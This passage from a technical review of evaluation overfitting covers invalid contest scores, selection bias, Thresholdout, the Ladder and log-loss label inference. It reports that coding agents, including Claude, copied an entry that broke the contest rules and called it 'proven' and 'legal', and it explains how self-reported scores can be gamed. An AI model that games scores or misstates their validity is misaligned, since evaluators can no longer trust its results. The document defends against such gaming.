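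A partial correction can leave most of the false gain in place. Idan3011 (2026), in *[Closed] Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU (val_bpb=0.2722)*, looked up counts for all 1,024 tokens to normalise them. The score rose from 0.2722 to 0.3922, and Idan3011 thought this increase was the whole effect of shared slots. Another participant found that the denominator was still wrong, corrected it and got 1.5134. Idan3011 closed the entry the same day.

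A different error appeared in April, when several entries mixed a language model with PPM, an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time. To combine the two, they had to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities. If a token had n bytes and probability p, they gave each byte a probability of p^(1/n). These byte probabilities multiply to p, so the conversion doesn't change the score when the language model is used alone.

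However, *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, shows with a small example that the byte probabilities do not sum to one. Suppose two two-byte tokens both begin with "a" and have probability 0.25 each, and the single-byte token "b" has probability 0.5. The first byte is then "a" with probability √0.25 + √0.25 = 1 and "b" with probability 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

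The conversion also makes PPM look useful. It spreads a token's penalty evenly over its bytes, including those that the language model could predict almost perfectly, such as the space before a word. PPM also predicts those bytes well, so it gets credit for removing a penalty that the conversion wrongly assigned to them. leon2k2k2k, who had submitted an entry of this kind, recomputed the score with valid byte probabilities and found that PPM made the predictions worse.

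| Entry or method | Score without the cache or PPM | Reported score with it | Score with valid probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoyiRa | 1.127 | 0.100 | No rerun reported |
| Idan3011 | 1.148 | 0.392 | 1.513 |
| PPM mixture, tested by leon2k2k2k | 1.083 | 1.032 | 1.121 |

The worst cases seem not to have reached the official leaderboard. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the organisers reproduced every record entry and used an automated agent to flag suspicious submissions for human review. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's analysis of the whole contest, *Parameter Golf* (2026), found that verified scores fell from 1.2244 to 1.058, with none below 1.0.

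Paudel and Sheshappanavar also used unverified scores, after excluding 48 entries that scored below 0.9 because they suspected leaks of validation data. They concluded that blending in short-sequence counts was the only technique that still clearly helped among competitive entries. But the PPM entries that leon2k2k2k criticised had scores reported as 0.90 to 1.014, so a cutoff at 0.9 would not remove them. Part of the apparent benefit of blending may therefore come from probabilities that summed to more than one.

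Invalid ideas also spread. OpenAI reports that when an entry outside the rules scored unusually well, other participants' coding agents sometimes copied and built on it. Two days after RoyiRa's submission, for example, another participant added the same kind of phrase cache to their code in a change co-written by Claude, which described the technique as "proven" and "legal".

### Can the score be gamed?

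Programs that report their own likelihoods, as AutoStan's do, can lower their NLPD without predicting any better. In AutoStan, one extra line that added 100 to every reported log density would have lowered the NLPD by 100 nats. Dürr writes that NLPD "cannot be gamed by over-or under-confident predictions", but strict propriety guarantees this only for normalised densities, and only on average over new data.

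As with AutoStan's exposed held-out responses, the solution is for the program to submit a forecast and for separate code to score it. A language model can submit probabilities for its whole vocabulary, and the evaluator can check that they sum to one and rescale them if they don't. For a continuous outcome, the program can submit a cumulative distribution, from which the evaluator derives the density, as Dürr did for TabPFN. A cumulative distribution rises from 0 to 1, so the resulting density cannot integrate to more than one. The outcome has to stay hidden until the forecast is fixed, because a program that could see it could place all its probability on the answer and still pass every check for normalisation.

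## Choosing among many Bayesian regression models by predictive density

Picking the best of many noisy scores can overstate how well the winning model predicts, even when every candidate's density is valid and computed without access to the outcomes. Statisticians have studied this problem closely in regression, where they choose which input variables to include. The candidates there come from a fixed list of variables instead of an agent's ideas, so the effect of selection is easier to measure.

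### The best of 20 equal candidates

The error in a held-out score averages zero for a candidate chosen in advance. If a candidate is instead chosen for having the best score, that score tends to be too high, because a favourable error makes a candidate more likely to win.

Suppose a search compares 20 candidates with a baseline model on 200 held-out points, and all 20 predict exactly as well as the baseline. As in the earlier example of two similar forecasts, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, so each average difference has a standard error of 0.007 nats. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the best candidate will seem to beat the baseline by about 0.013 nats, even though its true gain is zero.

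| Equal candidates | Average lead of the best (standard errors) | Apparent gain (nats per point) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.023 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of held-out points. With 20,000 points, the best of 20 would appear to gain only 0.0013 nats. AutoStan's late gains were often about that size with only 200 points, but its candidates were nearly identical, with less noise between them than this example assumes.

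All the candidates here are equally good, so selection harms only the reported score. When candidates differ in quality, a lucky one can beat a better one, which Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, call overfitting in model selection. Both this overfitting and selection-induced bias almost disappear if one candidate is far ahead. A true lead of 0.05 nats is seven standard errors in this example, so a candidate with that lead would win nearly every time.

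The errors of candidates scored on the same points can also be correlated. Suppose that any two candidates' errors have correlation ρ. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part and an individual part. The shared part raises or lowers all the candidates together and averages zero, so only the individual part contributes to the winner's expected gain, which is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain from 0.013 to 0.009 nats, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.004. If all 20 candidates are copies of one model, the gain is zero. Some correlation is likely even between very different candidates, since a baseline that scores badly by chance makes all 20 look good.

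### Leave-one-out cross-validation and PSIS-LOO

With only 100 observations, few statisticians can spare a separate validation set. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses every observation for both fitting and scoring. It removes one observation, fits the model to the rest, records the log density that the model gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for each observation in turn:

elpd = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

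where y₋ᵢ is the data without observation i. The total estimates the expected log predictive density (elpd), which is the total log density that the model would give to n new observations on average. It has no minus sign, so higher is better, and dividing it by −n gives an NLPD. With 200 observations, one unit of elpd is worth 0.005 nats per point. A cheaper version, 10-fold cross-validation, removes a tenth of the data at a time.

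Refitting a Bayesian model once per observation is slow. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, avoid the refits with a method called PSIS-LOO, which reuses the posterior draws from a single fit to all the data. Parameter values that make observation i likely are too common among those draws, because observation i helped to determine the posterior. Weighting each draw by 1/p(yᵢ | θ) corrects for this, and the estimate becomes a harmonic mean over the S draws:

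p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) ≈ 1 / [ (1/S) Σₛ 1/p(yᵢ | θ⁽ˢ⁾) ].

Small values dominate a harmonic mean. If two draws give the observation densities of 0.5 and 0.01, their ordinary average is about 0.26 but their harmonic mean is 0.02. For an unusual observation, a few draws can therefore determine the estimate. Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) fits a standard model of extreme values, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed ones. With 4,000 draws, it smooths the largest 190. The fitted distribution's shape parameter, k̂, measures how extreme the weights are. The usual advice is to trust the estimate for an observation if k̂ is at most 0.7 and otherwise to refit the model without that observation.

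PSIS-LOO can save a great deal of computing time. For a collection of protein-expression models, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives times of 125 days for exact leave-one-out, about five days for 10-fold cross-validation and less than a minute for PSIS-LOO, although k̂ exceeded 0.7 for several observations.

Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, checked PSIS-LOO in 100 runs on each of 37 combinations of models and data. They conclude that it is trustworthy only when k̂ is below 0.7 for every observation. Refitting the model for each observation, often considered the gold standard, can also fail, because it relies on a limited number of posterior draws. They therefore estimate the total error of each method, and these estimates flagged the cases where refitting failed and most of the failures of the faster methods. More draws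 will usually reduce these computational errors, but not the sampling error from having only n observations, which is the main source of selection-induced bias.

### Searching for a subset of 100 variables

Piironen and Vehtari measured the bias in simulated regressions with 100 input variables, 15 of which affected the outcome. They varied the number of training observations (100, 200 or 400) and the correlation between related variables, and generated 50 datasets for each combination. They then scored every selected model on 1,000 new observations.

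One hundred variables have about 10^30 possible subsets, so most of the methods used forward search. It starts with no variables, tries each one alone and keeps the best, then tries adding each of the others, and so on. After ten steps it has scored 955 models. Each step builds on the model chosen in the previous step, so errors from choosing variables that scored well by chance can accumulate.

With 100 observations, the variable subsets with the best 10-fold cross-validation scores predicted new data about as badly as a model with no variables, and sometimes worse. Along the search path, the cross-validation score rose well above the score on new data. The gap narrowed with more observations but was still visible at 400. The two scores agreed on average for the model with no variables and the model with all 100 variables, neither of which involved selection. The gap for the models in between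 must therefore come from the selection, not from a general fault in cross-validation.

The results were similar on five real datasets, which covered crime rates, radar returns (the "ionosphere" data), sonar signals, and gene activity in ovarian and colon cancer. The cancer datasets had 54 and 62 observations and more than 1,500 variables each. The bias was considerable for every method on the sonar data and both cancer datasets.

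On average, no selected model predicted better than Bayesian model averaging, which combines the forecasts of many subsets of variables and weights each subset by its posterior probability. Averaging avoids relying on one noisy comparison, but it may require measuring every variable for each new prediction, which can be expensive.

If a smaller model is necessary, Piironen and Vehtari recommend projection. The statistician builds the best full model, called the reference model, and then fits each smaller model to its predictions instead of to the original outcomes. In these experiments, the reference model was the average over subsets. In a linear regression, the smaller model's coefficients come from a least-squares fit to the reference model's fitted values. Its noise variance is the reference model's noise variance plus the average squared gap between the two sets of fitted values. The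 statistician searches for the subset whose whole forecast distribution is closest to the reference model's.

Projection reduces overfitting because the reference model has already filtered out much of the noise in the outcomes. With 100 observations, projection found models of 10 to 15 variables that predicted almost as well as the full average. Part of its advantage came from the reference model's prior, which assumed that most variables were irrelevant, and projection passed this information on. The models fitted directly to the data had a prior without this assumption. Projection also needs a good reference model, and Piironen and Vehtari acknowledge that nobody can produce one automatically.

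Cross-validation was still useful for deciding how many variables to keep. Once projection has put 100 variables in order, only 101 models remain to compare, and neighbouring ones have highly correlated scores. Piironen and Vehtari repeated the search with part of the data left out each time and used the left-out data to choose the number of variables. They took the smallest model that had a 95 per cent probability of staying within a chosen distance of the reference model's score. On independent data, these models stayed within that distance, but models chosen with a required probability of 50 per cent sometimes did not.

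### More settings, better scores, worse predictions

The same problem arises when a search tunes numerical settings. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) generated 1,000 classification datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each to minimise its cross-validated squared error. That error fell throughout the tuning, but the average error on new data fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

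They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has one scale setting for all input features, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. Yet the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version was significantly better only on the image data. Lower values are better throughout the table below.

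| Benchmark | Training points | Cross-validation error, simple | Cross-validation error, flexible | Test error, simple (%) | Test error, flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7 | 22.8 |
| Waveform | 400 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| German | 700 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5 | 25.8 |
| Image | 1,300 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A search that chose between the versions by cross-validation would have picked the flexible one in all four cases and been wrong in three. The flexible version was the right choice only on the benchmark with the most training data. Using the marginal likelihood instead did not solve the problem. In a similar experiment with another classifier, the flexible version had the better marginal likelihood on the heart data, but its test error was 19.8 per cent, against 16.7 per cent for the other version.

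Cawley and Talbot argue that a selection criterion's variance matters at least as much as its bias. A bias that is the same for every candidate doesn't change their ranking, but high variance can, even when the criterion is right on average.

A common shortcut is to tune the settings once on all the data and then run cross-validation with those settings fixed, which makes the error estimate too optimistic. On all 13 benchmarks, this gave a lower estimated error rate than repeating the tuning inside each fold, even with only two settings to tune. The largest difference was 1.2 percentage points, on breast cancer data where three competing classifiers differed by only 0.2 points. To avoid this bias, an agent would have to rerun its whole search for every fold, so keeping a test set aside until the end usually takes much less computation.

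### Why a useless variable can look good

A natural safeguard is to accept a change only if its gain is large compared with its standard error. However, Sivula and colleagues found that leave-one-out standard errors are least reliable when models make similar predictions. Most comparisons late in a search are between such models.

Take a normal regression with a known noise level and add one variable that has no real effect. Let z be its estimated coefficient divided by the coefficient's standard error. In large samples, z is a standard normal draw, and adding the variable changes the elpd as follows:

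gain estimated by leave-one-out = z²/2 − 1,

true gain on n new observations = −z²/2.

In the first line, z²/2 is the improvement in fit to the observed data, and leave-one-out in effect deducts 1 for the extra coefficient. The second line is never positive because the true coefficient is zero, so any nonzero estimate makes predictions worse.

| z | Estimated gain in elpd | True gain in elpd |
|---|---|---|
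| 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | +3.5 | −4.5 |

The more the useless variable appears to improve predictions, the more it harms them. Sivula and colleagues found this negative correlation in simulations with several kinds of regression. They also proved that the error of the estimated difference remains strongly skewed as the data grow, with a skewness of about −2.8 in this case. Neither formula above contains n, so a larger dataset does not help. The usual standard error doesn't reflect the problem because it measures only how the estimate varies, while the true difference also varies, in the opposite direction.

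When the data contain outliers that neither model can explain, Sivula and colleagues advise improving the models before comparing them, because the estimated difference between the models can be biased in either direction. When there are many candidate models, they advise against using cross-validation directly to pick one and recommend projection instead.

### Estimating the bias from the scores themselves

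Repeating an entire search can take days. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, estimate the bias from scores that the search has already computed. If K candidates are all equal to the baseline, their apparent gains should look like draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The largest gain should then average about

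Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K) × σ,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution and σ is the spread of the gains. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate σ from the upper half of the observed gains, since the best candidate comes from that half.

They distrust the winner's lead over the baseline whenever it is smaller than this number. In that case, they consider the candidates practically equivalent and recommend combining the forecasts instead of choosing a winner. With 20 candidates, the multiplier is 1.96, slightly above the exact value of 1.87. In the earlier example, σ is 1.4 units of elpd, so any lead below 2.8 units, or 0.014 nats per point, would be suspect. In simulations where no variable had any effect, the formula closely matched the average lead of the best candidate.

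McLatchie and Vehtari consider it safe to choose between two models when their elpd differs by more than 4 units. On 200 points, 4 units is 0.02 nats per point. This threshold is too low for long searches. If the search in the earlier example had 1,000 equally good candidates, the top-scoring one would lead by 4.6 units on average through luck alone.

McLatchie and Vehtari also correct the scores along a forward search. When adding a variable raises the score by an amount small enough to be luck, they subtract 1.5 times the gain expected from luck. The factor exceeds 1 because a variable chosen by luck usually makes predictions worse, so removing its apparent gain is not enough. They based the value 1.5 on a correlation reported for a single example, and they call the choice heuristic. In simulations with 100 variables, the corrected scores stopped rising close to the point where new data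 showed no further improvement. The correction understated the bias when there were only 100 observations, and the bias was negligible with 400. On real data, the correction was too strong for the sonar signals and too weak for some small models on other datasets, but it still led to better predictions than choosing the highest uncorrected score.

The formula assumes that the gains are independent. McLatchie and Vehtari warn that candidates with similar predictions violate this assumption. An agent that uses earlier scores to design its next candidate also violates it, and this adaptive reuse can produce a larger bias than the formula predicts.

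### Good prediction and the true model

Leave-one-out accepts a useless variable whenever z²/2 exceeds 1, which means z is above 1.41 or below −1.41. This happens 16 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of observations. A search that tests 20 unrelated useless variables accepts about three on average and has a 97 per cent chance of accepting at least one. In 1993, Jun Shao proved the corresponding result for squared error, that leave-one-out keeps a fixed chance of choosing a model larger than the true one even with unlimited data.

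Selection by log score lets these variables through because they barely worsen predictions. An accepted useless variable worsens them by about 1.8/n nats per point on average, which is 0.009 nats with 200 observations and about two millionths of a nat with a million. More data does not make this loss easier to detect, because the loss shrinks as fast as the noise in the comparison.

A useless variable can still improve the score on a separate validation set. By the same kind of calculation, the chance of this is 35 per cent if the validation set is as large as the training set and 18 per cent if it is ten times as large. The chance approaches zero only if the ratio of validation to training data keeps growing. BIC, the criterion in the Automatic Statistician, accepts a variable only if z² exceeds log n. With 200 observations, it accepts about 2 per cent of useless variables, and this rate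 falls towards zero as the data grow, but it also rejects more variables with small, real effects.

Leaving out a real effect can improve prediction. With n observations, estimating a coefficient lowers the log score by about 1/(2n) nats per point, while including the effect raises it by about b²/2, where b is the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the variable, measured in noise standard deviations. With 100 observations, an effect smaller than 0.1 is therefore not worth estimating. Even so, the model with the best score is often larger than the true model.

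In Piironen and Vehtari's simulations, ranking variables by their posterior probability of belonging in the model identified the 15 relevant ones slightly better than projection did, but projection gave better and more consistent predictions. They recommend keeping all the variables in a full Bayesian model if prediction is the only aim and measuring them costs nothing. *To select or not to select* (Riha and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes "predictively consistent priors" as an alternative to selection. Someone who wants to know whether a particular term is real should look at the posterior distribution of its coefficient, which Sivula and colleagues suggest can be more informative than the difference in scores.

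## The reusable holdout and the Ladder: how badly a reused set can mislead

The selection corrections described so far assume that nobody designed a candidate in response to an earlier score. An automated search violates this assumption from its second round, because the agent reads one score before it writes the next candidate. Later candidates depend on the held-out points through those scores. In the worst case, the error grows much faster with the number of candidates than it would without this dependence.

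### Two rates of error

Most of the theory concerns scores between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's error rate. For one candidate chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score on n held-out points differs from the population score by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). For k candidates chosen in advance, the k probabilities add up to at most

2k exp(−2ε²n).

Holding this total at a small fixed value gives an error ε of order √(ln k / n). With n = 10,000 points and k = 1,000 candidates, that is about 0.03.

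In an adaptive search, the sum has to cover every candidate that some sequence of scores could have produced, not just the 1,000 that the agent tested. An error rate on n points can take n + 1 values, so there are up to (n + 1)^k possible sequences of k scores. The logarithm of that number, k ln(n + 1), replaces ln k in the bound. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error is then of order √(k / n), or about 0.3 in the same example. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) describes this change as an exponential loss in k.

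### How chance winners add up

Errors of this order can occur with a simple procedure, which Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse in *The Ladder*. A searcher submits random guesses and combines those that score well by chance.

Suppose that 10,000 yes-or-no labels were decided by coin flips, and that the searcher submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set gets about half the labels right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the luckiest gets about 51.6 per cent. The searcher keeps the 500 or so sets that scored above 50 per cent and takes their majority guess for each label. These sets average 50.4 per cent, so on a typical label 252 of the 500 guesses are right, give or take 11. That average is only two more than half, but it applies to every label, so the majority is right on about 57 per cent of them. If the searcher also reverses the guesses in the sets that scored below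 50 per cent and includes them, the figure rises to 60 per cent, though the majority is still right only half the time on new data.

The rate √(k / n) omits a constant, which is about a third here. The searcher needed only one adaptive step, the final vote, because all 1,000 sets could have been written before any were scored. An honest search can do something similar when it merges many changes that each scored slightly better than the baseline.

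With more than two classes, random guesses are right less often and the procedure works less well. Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit to the test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their best method started from a good model's predictions and gained about 3 percentage points using 5,000 scores on 50,000 images, although √(k / n) is 0.32. Retests of popular benchmarks have also found less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

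### Ten thousand useless variables

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) produced the same effect with a fairly ordinary analysis. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 noise variables and a random label. They used half the cases as the training set and the other half as the validation set, which they call the holdout.

The simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a size of at least 0.01 in each, which is one standard deviation for pure noise. Of these, the analyst took the variables with the strongest training correlations and predicted the label by adding them up, giving each the sign of its correlation. With 500 variables, this classifier was right on over 63 per cent of the cases in both sets, although no classifier can do better than 50 per cent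 on new cases from this source.

A simple calculation reproduces the size of the effect. About 5 per cent of the 10,000 noise variables, or roughly 500, pass both checks by luck. Each alone would predict the validation labels with about 50.6 per cent accuracy, and the sum of all 500 reaches 63 per cent. Because accuracy is so similar on the two sets, even a careful reader could conclude that the classifier had not overfitted.

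Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the regression version of this trap, known as Freedman's paradox. If an analyst uses the same data to select variables and then test them, worthless variables look significant. According to Dwork and colleagues, cross-validation would not have prevented the error in their experiment, because the analyst would still have chosen the variables and judged the result on the same data.

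### Thresholdout

Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the validation set. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can learn about the validation set only by asking for averages, such as a model's error rate. The program works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and add random noise to T.
2. For each question, compute the average on the training set and on the validation set.
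3. Add fresh noise to the threshold and compare it with the gap between the two averages. If the gap is smaller, return the training average.
4. If the gap is larger, return the validation average plus noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for T.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The threshold limits how often the program discloses anything substantial. In step 3, the analyst gets back a number they already had from the training data, and learns only that the validation average is close to it. The noise limits what each answer reveals about individual points. Replacing one of 10,000 points changes an average by at most 0.0001, so noise of about 0.01 hides the change almost completely. The answers would have been nearly as likely if any one point had been different, a property known as differential privacy. An analyst who can't tell which points are in the set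 can't fit a model to them. Each disclosure still reveals a little, and this adds up over many disclosures, so the program needs a budget.

Dwork and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with T set to 0.04. For a useless variable, the training and validation correlations typically differ by about 0.014, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training correlation, and the analyst's choice of variables hardly depended on the validation set. A classifier built this way fits the training set much better than the validation set, so the gap exceeds the threshold and Thresholdout reveals the overfitting. If the gap was smaller than 0.04, the reported accuracy could still be off by up to that amount. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak real relation to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

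Thresholdout also has a proof that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the population value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n². But the proof requires a very large validation set, as well as a higher threshold and more noise than the experiment used. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment, whose success is evidence about one simulated analysis.

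### The Ladder

A keep-or-revert search needs an accurate score only for the best candidate so far. Blum and Hardt use this to design the Ladder, a simpler mechanism for competition leaderboards where lower scores are better. The Ladder stores the best score so far and a step size η. If a new candidate beats the stored score by more than η, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and stores it. Otherwise it returns the old score, and the participant learns only that the candidate did not beat that score by more than η.

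Because scores lie between 0 and 1 and each release lowers the best by about η or more, there can be only about 1/η releases. A history therefore consists mostly of repeated values, and one can describe it by listing the few rounds with a release and the scores released. This makes the number of possible histories far smaller than (n + 1)^k. A larger step reduces it further but makes the reported score coarser. The sampling error is of order √(1/(ηn)), ignoring logarithms, and it equals η when η is about n^(−1/3). With that choice, the reported best score differs from the true best by at most the order of

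(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3).

For 10,000 points and 1,000 candidates, this is about 0.12, and with a million candidates it rises only to 0.13. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can have a worst-case error smaller than order √(ln k / n), even when the candidates are fixed in advance.

The next table gives the number of held-out points that the published bounds require for an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The formulas for the first two rows come from *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019). The Ladder's bound covers only the best score, while the others cover every score.

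| Use of the held-out data | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates fixed in advance, one set | 530 | 875 |
| Adaptive, with a fresh set for each candidate | 530,000 | 875 million |
| Adaptive, Thresholdout with a budget of one | 1.7 million | 2.8 million |
| Adaptive, Ladder | 43,000 | 67,000 |

For 1,000 candidates, the proof for Thresholdout requires more data than collecting a new set for each one. Its advantage appears only in very long searches. The Ladder needs much less data because its guarantee is weaker, but that guarantee is usually enough for a keep-or-revert search.

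### The Ladder in practice

Choosing η before a competition starts is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without it. This version compares the new candidate with the previous best on each data point and releases a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired differences. They call the rule heuristic because the usual significance test is not valid when candidates are chosen adaptively.

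They tested the Ladder against the voting procedure on 4,000 random labels. Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions, normally reports every score to five decimal places, and with that much detail the reported score soon moved far from the true score. Under the Ladder, the bias stayed small, because each random set of guesses that takes the lead makes the lead harder to take again, and only a handful of sets end up in the vote.

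"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also replays 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Kaggle had scored them on 3,600 public test cases during the contest and 8,400 private ones at the end. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the private top ten, only the sixth and eighth places changed, and their scores did not differ significantly. The replay shows that the Ladder does little harm in a contest with little overfitting, but this competition had too little overfitting to test whether the Ladder prevents the damage.

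Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later found a procedure that substantially biases the original Ladder. Adding noise to the comparisons and the released scores defeats this procedure and reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), again ignoring logarithms. He also proves that a mechanism whose released scores stay close to the measured ones cannot do better than n^(−1/3). *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the protection also weakens when one participant holds several accounts, because the Ladder then needs data in proportion to their number. The same should apply to a team of agents that pool what they learn while each keeps a separate best score.

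Blum and Hardt suggest that their result may explain why reusing held-out data often does little harm. An analyst who uses the data only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect running the Ladder. AutoStan and autoresearch work similarly, but their agents accept improvements of any size and see the exact scores of the candidates they reject.

### Yes-or-no feedback

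Returning only "accept" or "reject" can reveal even less. Dwork and colleagues analyse this case with a method called SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the validation set and stops after a fixed number of yeses.

Suppose an agent may test 1,000 changes and the search stops after the fifth acceptance. Depending on which changes are accepted, the search could produce about 8 × 10¹² different candidates. If the errors are normally distributed, keeping the chance of any false acceptance below 5 per cent across all of them would require an improvement of about 7.7 standard errors for each acceptance. For 1,000 comparisons fixed in advance, 3.9 standard errors would be enough. The stricter threshold roughly doubles the improvement required with the same data, or quadruples the data needed to establish a given improvement.

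Several papers from 2026 apply this kind of counting to AI agents. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) derives the size of a reusable validation set from the number of accepted changes, since rejected changes do not alter the agent's stored skills. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) limits false acceptances by counting possible sequences of decisions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses compression to study why research agents overfit so little.

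### Computational limits

Hardt and Ullman (2014) prove in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient program can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the questions are fixed in advance, simple averages remain accurate for a number of questions that is almost exponential in n.

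The proof constructs an analyst who knows the true distribution but not which points are in the program's sample. The analyst uses accurate answers to identify these points one at a time, asking about n² questions for each. Once the analyst knows nearly all of them, they can ask a question for which the sample is badly unrepresentative. Encryption prevents the program from extracting information about the distribution from the questions.

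Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n² questions, which nearly matches what efficient programs based on differential privacy can achieve. Both limits require data with many variables. If the number of variables is of order n², the lower limit holds even for a program with unlimited computing time.

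For a validation set of 10,000 points, n² is 100 million, far more than the few hundred rounds of a typical search. The limit also applies to an analyst who is trying to cause an error and already knows the distribution, so it has little bearing on ordinary model improvement. Thresholdout and the Ladder are compatible with the limit because neither guarantees an accurate answer to every query. Thresholdout stops answering when its budget runs out, and the Ladder withholds the scores of candidates that do not clearly improve on the best.

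### What a log score reveals about hidden labels

All of these arguments depend on how much information each score carries, and a log score can carry far more than an accuracy score. Accuracy on 512 labels can take only 513 values, so it holds at most about 9 bits. The log score adds up a penalty for each point that depends on the probability submitted, so with suitable probabilities, every possible set of labels produces a different total.

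Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* that a single exact log score can reveal every label in a dataset, for any finite number of classes. When scores have limited precision, recovering the labels generally takes more than one score. Recovery is still possible when the scores are noisy, though it can take much more computation.

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, demonstrated the problem in a real competition on cervical cancer screening. He recovered all 512 hidden labels, each one of three classes, from fewer than 100 log scores. Without training a classifier, he reached a perfect score of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848. Kaggle based the final ranking on a larger set that included labels he had not recovered, and he fell to 225th.

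Normal changes to a model would not extract labels this way, because the submitted probabilities have to be chosen for the purpose. But an agent that can submit any probabilities and read the score to many digits can learn the labels even if the data files are hidden. Reporting fewer digits slows this down. Whitehill recommends judging contestants only on data on which they have never received a score.

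### Putting limits on the log score

Hoeffding's inequality, Thresholdout and the Ladder all require a fixed limit on how much one point can contribute to the average, and the log score has no such limit. If a model gives a probability of one in a billion to an outcome that happens, that point alone adds 0.10 nats to the average over 200 points. Noise that would hide one point's effect on an error rate is too small to hide a change of that size.

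Clipping a probability only after the outcome is known makes the score improper, as Ye and colleagues proved. A safer way is to mix every forecast f with a small share λ of a broad distribution u that is fixed in advance:

q(y) = (1 − λ) f(y) + λ u(y).

The mixture's probabilities still sum to one, and its penalty never exceeds −log(λ u(y)). For a yes-or-no event, with λ = 0.01 and u giving each answer a probability of one half, the maximum is 5.3 nats. For a language model with 8,192 tokens, the same λ and a uniform u, it is 13.6 nats per token. Even when the protection is unnecessary, mixing adds at most 0.01 nats per point to the penalty.

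The developer has to treat q as the model's forecast and also use it in deployment. If the evaluator adds the mixture only for scoring, the developer scores best by submitting an f that is slightly too confident. For example, when the true probability is 0.2, the best f is 0.197, because mixing raises it to 0.2.

For continuous outcomes, the density u must also stay above some minimum wherever an outcome can fall, which is possible only if the outcomes have a limited range. With λ = 0.01, a uniform density over 40 units limits the penalty to 8.3 nats, even for outliers like those in AutoStan's regression.

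The score also needs a lower limit, because mixing does not prevent narrow spikes of density like those in the Southampton challenge. One solution is to record outcomes in intervals of fixed width and score the average density over the interval. With intervals of 0.01, the average density cannot exceed 100, so the score cannot fall below −4.6 nats.

The score now has a range of 12.9 nats, so the standard bounds apply once the error is multiplied by 12.9. For 1,000 candidates fixed in advance and 10,000 held-out points, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.30 nats with 95 per cent confidence. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.71 nats, as in the earlier normal example, a normal approximation would give a limit of about 0.03 nats. Hoeffding's limit is larger because it must hold even when the scores at every point are as extreme as the range allows. It is far too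 loose to confirm the gains of a few thousandths of a nat that AutoStan's agent accepted late in its runs.

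## New test sets for ImageNet and private scores on Kaggle

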